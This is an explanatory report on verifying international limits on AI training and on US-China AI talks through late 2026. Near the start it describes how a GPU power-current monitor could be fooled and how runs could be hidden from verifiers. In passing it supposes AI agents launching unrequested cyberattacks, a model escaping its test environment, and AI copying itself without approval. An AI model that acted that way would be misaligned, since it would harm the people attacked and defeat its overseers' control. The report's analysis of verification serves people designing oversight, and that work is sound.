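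*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a second test, which used real hardware. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded over 23 hours of activity. He taught the monitor what permitted work looked like so that it could flag anything else. It caught all 188 periods of training that he had hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a data centre that monitored 10,000 chips individually would get over 1,100 false alarms an hour.

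The monitor's main weakness is the recording of permitted work used to set its alarm level. Kimpson set the level so that 5% of the recorded stretches would exceed it. If slightly more than 5% of the recording is secretly training, the level rises to match training. Adding 18 stretches of training to 340 of permitted work made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely, and nothing looked wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to control the chip during the recording.

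None of these devices proves what a particular training run involved. Harack and colleagues propose a way to check this without handing over the model, which would work roughly as follows:

1. During training, the developer's hardware produces a short digital fingerprint of the data, the code and each saved version of the model. The fingerprint identifies the material but doesn't reveal it.
2. The developer later takes the material to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together. The fingerprints show whether it is the same material.
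3. Software there tests it and reports only whether the run followed the rules.

One possible test is to repeat randomly chosen parts of the training and compare the results. If a developer faked 5% of the run, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of including at least one faked part. However, a developer might design data or code to pass such checks, and nobody has a reliable way to rule this out. A developer could also report one run honestly and hide a second run on other chips, so the total declared work has to match the meter readings.

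This kind of check is at an early stage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates proofs of training as still needing research and development. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that cuts the time needed to prove which model produced an answer from minutes to milliseconds, but it doesn't cover training. Harack describes how the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed that organisations can inspect each other's code and run it on private data from several of them. But they were cooperating, which is easier than checking an opponent.

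Harack and colleagues judge that governments can't yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

### Asking the staff

Whistleblower programmes and interviews can expose almost any kind of violation, including hidden data centres that no meter covers, because a secret project needs people and some of them may talk. Baker and colleagues consider these the simplest methods to set up. But employees also know commercial and military secrets, so a programme would need narrow limits on what they may report and to whom. A government could evade the programme by picking loyal staff, telling each of them little and threatening anyone who speaks.

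The chance that a secret project is exposed depends heavily on how many people are involved. If each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exposure is 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. As AI takes over more of the work of building AI, a secret project will need fewer people, so relying on insiders to report it will probably become less effective.

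### What would it take to trust a cap on training runs?

A cap limits how many calculations anyone may use to train a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats such caps as a stand-in for a direct rule against dangerous training, because nobody yet understands AI safety well enough to write one. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a cap of 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. A looser cap might be 10²⁶, the level at which several governments chose to apply extra scrutiny.

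An Nvidia H100 running at half its top speed performs about 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. The time a secret project would need to reach the cap is the cap divided by the combined speed of the hidden chips. The power figures assume 1.1 kilowatts per chip, including overheads.

| Hidden H100s | Power needed | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 kilowatts | 2 years | 200 years |
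| 1,000 | 1.1 megawatts | 12 days | 3 years |
| 28,000 | 31 megawatts | 10 hours | 6 weeks |
| 140,000 | 154 megawatts | 2 hours | 8 days |

Scher and colleagues would ban groups of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. The limit is so low because, as the table shows, a thousand chips could break the stricter cap in under two weeks. They would use no more power than a modest factory, so satellites would probably miss them. The looser cap is much easier to enforce, because breaking it within a few months takes around 10,000 chips or more, but it would allow models well beyond DeepSeek-R1. Better algorithms would also make any fixed cap less strict each year.

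The 28,000 chips in the table are 1% of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's usable computing power. That estimate could be off by a million chips or more, so it can't show whether 28,000 are missing. To find out, the United States would need to see Huawei's production records, an account of the smuggled chips and some evidence about military sites. China would need the same kind of access to American companies' data centres and to the American government's classified ones. The five largest American cloud companies own about 14 million H100s' worth of chips, so a 1% error there would hide 140,000. China might reasonably insist that the margin of error be the same number of chips for both sides rather than the same percentage.

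Each side would also need meters in the registered data centres, random checks of declared training runs, and inspections at short notice. These measures would make it slow to hide a run inside a monitored site. If the overhead that Kimpson and colleagues found in small experiments also applied to large runs, a hidden run on 28,000 chips that would normally take six weeks would take between 11 and 22.

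Rivals need to detect violations quickly because catching one after someone has trained and copied the model is of limited use. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A rival that spotted the building work early would have about that long to respond. It might get no warning if the violator used chips and buildings it already had.

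Several mediocre methods may be good enough when combined. If three methods each have a 15% chance of catching a violation, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 39%, which is enough in the example where τ had to be one third. To reach 89%, each method would need a 52% chance. But the failures may not be independent, since a state that can hide a building from satellites can probably also keep its staff quiet.

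How much doubt to accept about compliance is ultimately a political choice. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Daley says neither number came from a technical expert. He expects opponents of an AI agreement to treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it. Governments would then demand more access, and the other side would offer less because it would be more afraid of spying. He suggests that both sides test monitoring systems in advance to measure what cheating the systems miss and what secrets they leak. The tests wouldn't settle the argument, but they would make some exaggerated claims harder to defend.

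### Which safety research can rivals share?

Verification can limit what a rival does, and sharing safety research could make whatever the rival still does less dangerous. A government might hesitate to share this research because it can also make AI more useful. For example, training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers made them both better behaved and more capable.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest asking whether joint work on a topic could push forward the world's most advanced AI, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, such as planting a hidden flaw in shared software. They apply these questions to four areas of research.

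| Area | Safer to share | Riskier to share |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to prove how much computing power a run used | Details of how existing chips work |
| Common procedures | A definition of an AI incident, standards for protecting model weights | Detailed practices for national security |
| Infrastructure | General software for running safety tests | A computing cluster, which could also train dangerous models |
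| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased answers | Ways to bring out a model's most dangerous abilities |

Verification suits cooperation between rivals because it mostly confirms claims that a developer has already made, so it needn't teach anyone to build better AI. The main danger is that one side might plant a flaw in the verification tools that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues propose reducing this risk by developing the tools in public and paying people to find faults in them. Common procedures are also suitable because they mainly consist of what both sides already know.

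Evaluations are harder to share. To find out whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, testers may need to know the grid's weak points. Testers also try to get the best performance out of the model, and the techniques they use can be valuable in themselves. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products. A good test of a dangerous ability can also guide someone trying to develop that ability in a model.

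These questions cover the risks of sharing but not the benefits, and the easiest topics to share may not be the most useful. A shared definition of an incident does little to stop an AI from escaping control, while a reliable method for preventing AI from copying or improving itself without permission would do much more. Bucknall and colleagues think a state could share such a method if it reduced the global risk and gave away no sensitive information. But if the method also let a Chinese lab deploy powerful systems sooner, an American official would have to weigh the lower risk of disaster against a smaller lead.

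Researchers already cooperate more than their governments do. American and Chinese scientists write more papers together than scientists from any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as American researchers' main foreign partner on AI safety.

Joint work on verification may be the best place for governments to start, because they can do it before agreeing to any limits. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is moving too fast to wait that long, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing, which could begin as separate national exercises or unofficial ones. Kimpson's experiment needed only one chip, a current sensor and a very small model, so laboratories in both countries could repeat it, and try to fool it, without revealing anything about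 their best systems.

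## What have Washington and Beijing agreed, and how did they bargain?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. An American official says they also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Neither government had promised to limit AI development, and they had announced no way of checking each other's promises.

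### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In October 2023, in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison urged Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to meet and explain how each judged the risks of AI, what his government was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting risks. A group of American and Chinese scientists and other experts would advise both leaders. They wanted the two countries to go first because an understanding between them would cover the most dangerous systems without requiring nearly 200 governments to agree. Other countries would join later, perhaps through an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants.

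Biden and Xi met near San Francisco the next month and agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Fudan University traces the official talks to that agreement. Their officials held one session, in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues for new talks but accepts that Geneva brought no meaningful progress.

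In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their summaries of the meeting. The statement covers a single decision, so it is hard to misread. It also required very little of either side, since the United States, Britain and France had made the same promise in 2022 and there was no sign that China wanted to let a computer launch its missiles. The statement is probably most useful within each government, where an official who proposes to automate part of the nuclear command system now has to explain why the president should break that commitment.

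aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue*, gives Geneva more credit than Carnegie does, because an agreement came out of the talks later. But there was no second session, and direct official contact on AI safety then froze until Trump went to Beijing in May 2026.

### Beijing, May 2026

Four days after Trump left Beijing, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two presidents had agreed on a government dialogue about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that the United States had made no similar announcement and that China had given no date. Trump had mentioned little beyond working together on safety standards. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more enthusiastic, calling planned talks on "AI protocols" one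 of the visit's three most important achievements, aisafetychina reports.

The two governments also described their wider relationship differently. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) observes that Washington publicized deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine. Both spoke of a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". The White House based it on "fairness and reciprocity", and by September the Chinese text also included "respect".

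China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, later explained what these words meant to Beijing. Respect includes respect for each side's territorial integrity and core interests, by which China means Taiwan above all. Fairness includes not seeking "unilateral absolute advantages", according to Wang Qi's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Taken literally, that would rule out Trump's goal of unchallenged technological dominance. American officials presumably didn't think they had agreed to give up that goal. Diplomats often use vague phrases so that both sides can sign. This does little harm in a general description of a relationship, but it would be more dangerous in a rule about when to warn the other side that an AI has escaped.

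Carnegie attributes Washington's interest in talks to cybersecurity. By May, American models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models would probably soon be able to find such flaws too. Bessent had also warned of large-scale attacks on American banks. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) said instead that Washington was afraid of losing the AI race, particularly after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Those partnerships can't be why the talks began, since the presidents had agreed to hold them two months earlier.

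### Washington, September 2026

Bessent and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan on 20 September. Bessent proposed that each country tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than a treaty. Bessent wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency". The American side had also planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, but the two governments did not include this in what they later announced.

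The next day, Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) reported that Bessent said both sides had already agreed to an incident line. Stanciuc noted that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. Beijing gave its answer after Xi's visit to Washington, when each government published its own list of results. The American wording below comes from The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

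| | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Incident channel** | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

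The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout, although the White House had reported agreement on Trump's preferred label, "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). This is harmless for now, because everyone knows the two names mean the same thing. But if a later agreement limited "super intelligence", readers might disagree about whether it covered every chatbot or only AI far beyond human ability.

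Wang Yi went slightly further than either list, saying that the presidents had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse of AI, as The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports. An agreement to exchange views does not commit either government to preventing misuse.

Separately, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The Chinese text does not link it to AI, but the memorandum might matter as much as the AI channel. If an uncontrolled AI agent attacked a power station, military officers would have to decide quickly whether an enemy had ordered the attack.

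### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that he wanted the two countries to use the dialogue to swap best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that their interests would not always coincide. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plans did not include a commitment to slow development.

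Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought AI should have at least minimum guardrails but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation to hold the technology back.

Bessent described something more specific. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he gives the understanding in three ways:

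- Humans should always be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These versions promise different things. If a general orders an attack and a swarm of drones then picks its own targets for six hours, that satisfies the third version, because a human launched the operation. It breaks the first if choosing a target counts as a military decision, and it may or may not break the second. The word "involved" is also weak, since it covers a person who presses a button every time the computer recommends it.

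In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but the account doesn't mention military decisions. It is short, and Xi's remark is compatible with what Bessent said, so Beijing may well agree with him. In 2024, however, both governments put the promise about nuclear weapons in writing. If a Chinese commander later delegates a major decision to AI, Beijing can say that it accepted only a general principle.

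### Has the dialogue met?

The US-China dialogue on AI has met at least once. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry counts the September talks in New York as the "first dialogue", which explains why both governments called the November session the "next exchange". Before the September talks, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described them as the first such dialogue under the Trump administration, which allows for the earlier talks in Geneva.

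It is unclear whether a separate session took place in November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described one as planned for that month, and the accounts of the Shenzhen summit don't mention one. Bessent had said that the summit would advance the dialogue, so the governments may be counting the presidents' conversation as the session. If so, it is hard to see how the presidents settled technical details in a meeting that also covered tariffs, farm goods, Iran and Taiwan.

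Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects them to address tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports in each direction and the future of the trade truce. Reports of the planned meeting do not mention a new AI agreement. The two governments also intend to draw up an action plan for their relationship, and that plan could include AI.

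### What the agreements leave out

Nobody has said publicly which incidents call for an alert. Berkowitz (2026) raised this in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and also asked what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes (2026) added in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* that nobody had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

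Chinese officials seem to know that this is a problem. A person involved in the negotiations told 玉渊谭天, a Chinese state media account, that time had been very short in September and that the two sides had left specific issues for November. The account's commentary, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, proposes that they first define a "major risk" and a serious loss of control, then settle which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do about a country that doesn't report. These proposals are sensible, but none of them appears in the published terms.

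The missing details would matter within hours of an incident. Suppose OpenAI's agents launched another cyberattack that nobody had asked for, this time on a Chinese bank. OpenAI would probably find out before the American government did, and might spend a day working out what had happened. An official would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report and whom to call. Beijing would want to know how to stop the agents, but a useful answer might reveal how OpenAI's systems work.

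Whether a government sends a warning also depends on what it expects to gain. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Beijing will mistake the incident for a deliberate attack and retaliate if Washington keeps quiet, but only a 2% chance if Washington warns it promptly. Washington then gains by warning if retaliation would be more than 12.5 times as bad as the embarrassment and lost secrets. Retaliation seems likely to be that bad after an attack on a bank. But if a model breaks out of its test environment and its developer catches it before it leaves the company's systems, there is no risk of retaliation, so the government has little selfish reason to mention it. The channel will therefore probably carry few reports of such near misses, though the other country's engineers might learn a lot from them.

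A state that attacked on purpose could also use the channel to blame a runaway model. The country it attacked would therefore want evidence, such as records of what the agents had done, but the two governments have not announced any rules for providing it.

The agreements also place no duties on AI companies. Abiri suggests in Caixin that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods comes close, but it would leave each government free to require no tests.

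### Should AI be tied to other issues?

Linkage, or trading progress on one issue for concessions on another, can produce deals that would be impossible one issue at a time. Suppose that if China made a promise about AI safety, the United States would gain 5 and China would lose 3. If the United States allowed certain chip sales, China would gain 6 and the United States would lose 4. Neither government would act without getting something in return, but if both acted, the United States would be better off by 1 and China by 3.

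A dispute over one part of a package deal can block the whole deal. If a deal has two parts, and each independently has an 80% chance of surviving domestic opposition, the whole deal has a 64% chance.

In September the Americans kept the incident channel separate from export controls. Greer said that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks, although according to Stanciuc, Beijing had sought to reopen these more consistently than anything else. China accepted the channel anyway. In Geneva, by contrast, the Chinese delegation had spent part of its only session complaining about restrictions. The separation held in November, when the presidents met in Shenzhen three days after Washington announced new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies.

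The AI dialogue is still partly tied to trade. It takes place within the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, and the officials who run it also negotiate over tariffs and rare earths. This has some advantages, because Bessent and He are powerful and meet often, and a finance minister has good reason to worry about AI attacks on banks. But if the trade truce collapses, the AI talks may collapse too.

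China has often broken off talks about shared dangers over other disputes. In August 2022 it suspended talks on climate change and several military contacts after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing could do the same with talks on AI. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to the relationship.

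Americans have tried linkage too, with mixed results. In 1974 Congress made normal trade with the Soviet Union depend on freedom to emigrate. Moscow rejected the terms because it didn't want to be seen giving in to a public demand. The number of Jews it allowed to leave fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, though the decline had begun before the law passed.

Keeping the incident channel separate from everything else therefore makes sense. Each country wants it for its own safety, so neither should need concessions, and a country that demands them in return for accepting warnings is mostly hurting itself. A limit on frontier AI, by contrast, would require the country in second place to give up its chance of catching up. Beijing would probably want chips or something equally valuable in exchange, so excluding chips from the talks, which made the small agreement easier to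 reach, would make a large one harder.

### What unofficial talks can do

Much of the conversation between the two countries takes place without diplomats, in private meetings of experts, scientists and retired officials, some of whom report back to their governments. Diplomats call this Track II. Participants can suggest an idea without committing anyone, and a government that dislikes the idea can disown it.

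The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading AI scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. The scientists met in Beijing in March 2024, two months before the official talks in Geneva, and published a list of red lines for AI systems. The red lines included copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, the scientists called for governments to prepare together for AI emergencies, including by reporting incidents. Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for AI incidents two years later.

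A second, longer-running series of talks, between Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, has covered AI and international security since October 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025) describes a meeting in Dubai in November 2025, where more than 30 people from the two countries discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers. They also worked through specific cases to see what each side meant by "loss of control". According to the Chinese commentary, officials needed to settle almost exactly these definitions first.

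It is hard to prove that such meetings change policy. Officials might have thought of an incident channel on their own, since Cold War hotlines are the obvious model. Chinese experts usually have to stay close to their government's position, and the American scientists who attend generally worry more about AI than the White House does. The two groups may agree more easily than their governments can.

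The Cold War offers some encouragement that private talks between scientists can help rival governments agree. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would make the arms race worse. Kosygin was indignant because he thought defending one's people was plainly moral. American scientists had been making the same argument to Soviet colleagues at private meetings for several years, and they continued. By 1972 the Soviet government had accepted a treaty limiting missile defences. Historians disagree about how much credit the scientists deserve, but people may be more willing to accept an argument from a colleague they have known for years than from an opponent's minister.

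American states could also cooperate with China directly. The Chinese commentary quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thinks California could go ahead while the federal government moves slowly. The state is home to most of the leading American AI companies, and it has signed climate agreements with Chinese provinces. But the Constitution forbids states to make binding agreements with foreign powers unless Congress consents, so without that consent California could do little more than share information and make nonbinding pledges.

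### Small steps in turn

Two governments can also make progress without signing anything. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that a country trapped in an arms race should announce a small concession, carry it out on schedule and invite its rival to reciprocate. If the rival does, the country takes a slightly bigger step. Otherwise the country can stop, having lost little. Each step has to be small enough to leave the country secure and visible enough for the rival to notice.

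In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would give up all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove all tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for use in battle) from its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar promises eight days later. This was faster than a treaty, which would have taken years, but neither promise came with inspections, and American officials later doubted that Russia had done everything it said it would.

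Washington and Beijing took two small steps on AI in 2024. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI at the United Nations in March, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries to use AI. Both countries gave up almost nothing by doing so. A more useful step would be for Washington to report one real incident through the new channel, including some embarrassing details, before the two sides agree on any threshold. Beijing could then respond with an incident of its own. If it didn't, Washington would have learned something about the channel while losing little.

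This method suits actions that a government can reverse, such as sending reports, which the United States can stop at any time. Small steps of this kind are unlikely to lead all the way to a halt, because the United States couldn't undo a year in which its companies paused while Chinese ones caught up.

### Useful habit or cheap talk?

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before anything goes wrong. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, similarly thinks that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make the two countries' relations more durable than friendship between their presidents can (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

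Regular talks let American and Chinese officials find out before a crisis whom to call and whether the two sides translate "loss of control" differently. Officials who have spoken every month for two years can probably also tell whether a counterpart is frightened or reading from a script. Without such contacts, a working phone line may be useless because nobody answers, as happened after the balloon incident of 2023.

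A sceptic would call the agreements cheap talk, which in game theory means messages that require no sacrifice to send and bind nobody. In the trust game, even a state that intends to race does better if its rival is careful, so it will promise to be careful too. A state that intends to be careful makes the same promise, so the rival can't tell from the promise which kind of state it faces. Xi's call for human control and Trump's minimum guardrails are both promises of this kind.

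Alerts can be better evidence of good faith than speeches because sending one can harm the government that sends it. A government that admits to an incident its rival would never have discovered has given away a secret and embarrassed one of its own companies. This isn't proof of good faith, since a government could report small incidents to hide a large one.

Sceptics also complain that talks relieve the pressure for a stronger agreement. A president asked why he hasn't limited dangerous AI can point to the dialogue, and Trump, who opposes a slowdown, has some use for that answer. But this does harm only if a stronger agreement is within reach, and there is little sign of one in 2026. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competing with each other, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The danger would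 be greater if American voters became alarmed enough to accept real limits and politicians offered them more talks instead.

The incident channel will be more than a gesture, and usable in an emergency, if by the middle of 2027 each government has named an office that answers at night, agreed on a list of incidents to report and held at least one drill. None of these steps requires either side to trust the other or slow down, so if they fail to take them, fear of losing the race is unlikely to be the reason.

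### Who else might pay for a bargain?

Great powers have often settled their differences in ways that harmed other people. In 1971 Nixon and Kissinger kept supporting Pakistan's military ruler while his army killed huge numbers of civilians, by many estimates hundreds of thousands, in what is now Bangladesh. They did so partly because he was carrying their secret messages to Beijing. The opening to China that followed is among the most admired achievements of Realpolitik.

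Taiwan has the most to fear from a bargain today. Trump has said that arms sales to the island could be "a very good negotiating chip" with China. In September a White House review was still holding up a package worth over $14 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank. Heritage's *Xi Comes to Washington* argues that the United States should base these sales on Taiwan's security needs and American law, and not use them as leverage in negotiations with Beijing. In 1982 Ronald Reagan assured Taiwan that he had not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales to the island.

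Nothing in the published record suggests that Trump has traded Taiwan's security for China's cooperation on AI. Xinhua reports that he told Xi in Shenzhen that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, but Biden had said the same. It would also be strange to concede Taiwan's security for something as modest as the incident channel. Larger deals are more worrying. If Washington wanted China to accept a limit on frontier AI, Beijing might well demand concessions on Taiwan in return, and a president who believed that superintelligence could kill everyone might think the trade worthwhile.

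In October 2019 the United States restricted exports to several Chinese AI companies, including SenseTime and Megvii, on human rights grounds. It said that their technology helped to repress Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. If all American export controls become negotiable, these restrictions will too.

Defenders of such bargains can rightly reply that an AI catastrophe would also kill Taiwanese and Uyghurs, who therefore share an interest in preventing one. But neither group takes part in the negotiations, and the people who do also decide how large the danger is and what to give up to reduce it. A government that exaggerated the danger could justify almost any concession.

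The defence is stronger when a government offers concessions that are its own to make. Washington could lower tariffs or let Chinese companies rent more computing power, and Americans would bear most of the burden. Even then, it would need to consider how China might use the chips, because hardware that trains a chatbot can also help police in Xinjiang recognise faces.

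## What can other countries do while the two strongest compete?

An AI catastrophe could harm people everywhere, but most governments are not part of the US-China talks. Some of them control things both rivals need, such as chipmaking machines, electricity and access to customers. Their influence depends on whether they could withhold these things without hurting themselves more than the rivals, and on whether they want safer AI or simply more of it.

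### What other countries have to bargain with

Chipmaking gives other countries their strongest leverage. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory, and Japan supplies many of the chemicals and machines that chip factories use. Together, these four could cut off most of the supply of new frontier chips, including to American companies. They are unlikely to try, because all four rely on the United States for protection. ASML's best machines also use a light source made in San Diego, so Washington could halt their production. Even if the four did cut off supply, developers would keep the millions of chips they already have.

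A country that controls one choke point may be vulnerable at another. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes simple chips, because it feared the owner was moving technology to China. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, carmakers warned of shortages within weeks, and the Dutch suspended their order in November.

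Countries with spare electricity can offer sites for data centres. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Other countries have the remaining tenth or so, but their share could grow as companies look abroad for electricity. A host country could require these companies to keep records of large training runs. The host's bargaining position improves once a company has spent billions on a building it can't move. But the chips go out of date within several years, and the host usually needs American permission to get new ones.

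The European Union has some power over developers because it controls access to a large market. Its AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for companies that make general-purpose models. A developer that earns $3 billion a year in Europe would accept a testing rule that costs it $100 million, but it would leave if a rule delayed its models worldwide and it expected to lose $20 billion from the delay. The Act also mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe, so it may largely not apply to a lab that keeps a new model to itself and uses it to speed up AI research, which is the case that most worries Dario Amodei.

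Europe has also become less keen to use this power. Tanner and colleagues note that the EU has delayed the Act's rules on high-risk uses by 16 months. The London think tank Chatham House says the "Brussels Effect", in which other countries copy European rules, has yet to appear in AI.

Talent gives a government less leverage over companies, because researchers can move. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its owner is American. Talent is probably more useful inside government. Britain promised its AI Security Institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than a big lab spends in a week. That money can still buy useful expertise, because testing a model costs far less than building one. However, the institute depends on companies for access to their models.

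Finally, small countries have votes at the UN. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The vote couldn't force an American company to give the panel any data. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China can both veto its resolutions.

### What have the summits and treaties achieved?

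| Forum | Does it bind anyone? | Does it include both rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | No | Yes, both signed |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | No | China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement |
| Paris summit, 2025 | No | China signed, the United States and Britain declined |
| India summit, 2026 | No | Yes, both endorsed the declaration |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | No | Yes, though the United States opposed the panel |
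| Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | Yes, countries that ratify it | No, the United States signed but has not ratified |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | Its members, but with no known limits on AI | No, only China |

The forums that included both rivals required little of them. At Bletchley Park in England, governments agreed that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm and that they should study the risks together. In Seoul, 16 companies, including the Chinese lab now called Z.AI, promised to say which risks would make them stop developing a model. The Paris statement was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, and Britain refused to sign it partly because it thought the text didn't adequately address national security. In New Delhi, more than 80 countries endorsed a voluntary declaration that critics thought was too vague to protect anyone.

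The most useful result of the Bletchley summit may be the International AI Safety Report, in which scientists review the evidence about AI's dangers. According to the House of Lords Library, the 2025 edition distinguishes active loss of control from passive loss of control, in which people stop overseeing AI systems properly. American and Chinese officials still have to agree on definitions like this. Participants in a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said that the reports' categories, such as misuse and malfunction, now appear in Chinese AI law. Anonymous remarks are weak evidence, but if they are right, a non-binding report has influenced the law in one of the two strongest AI powers.

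The Seoul summit also led to a network of government institutes that test AI models. The network has run joint tests to make its members' methods easier to compare. Its members include the United States but not China.

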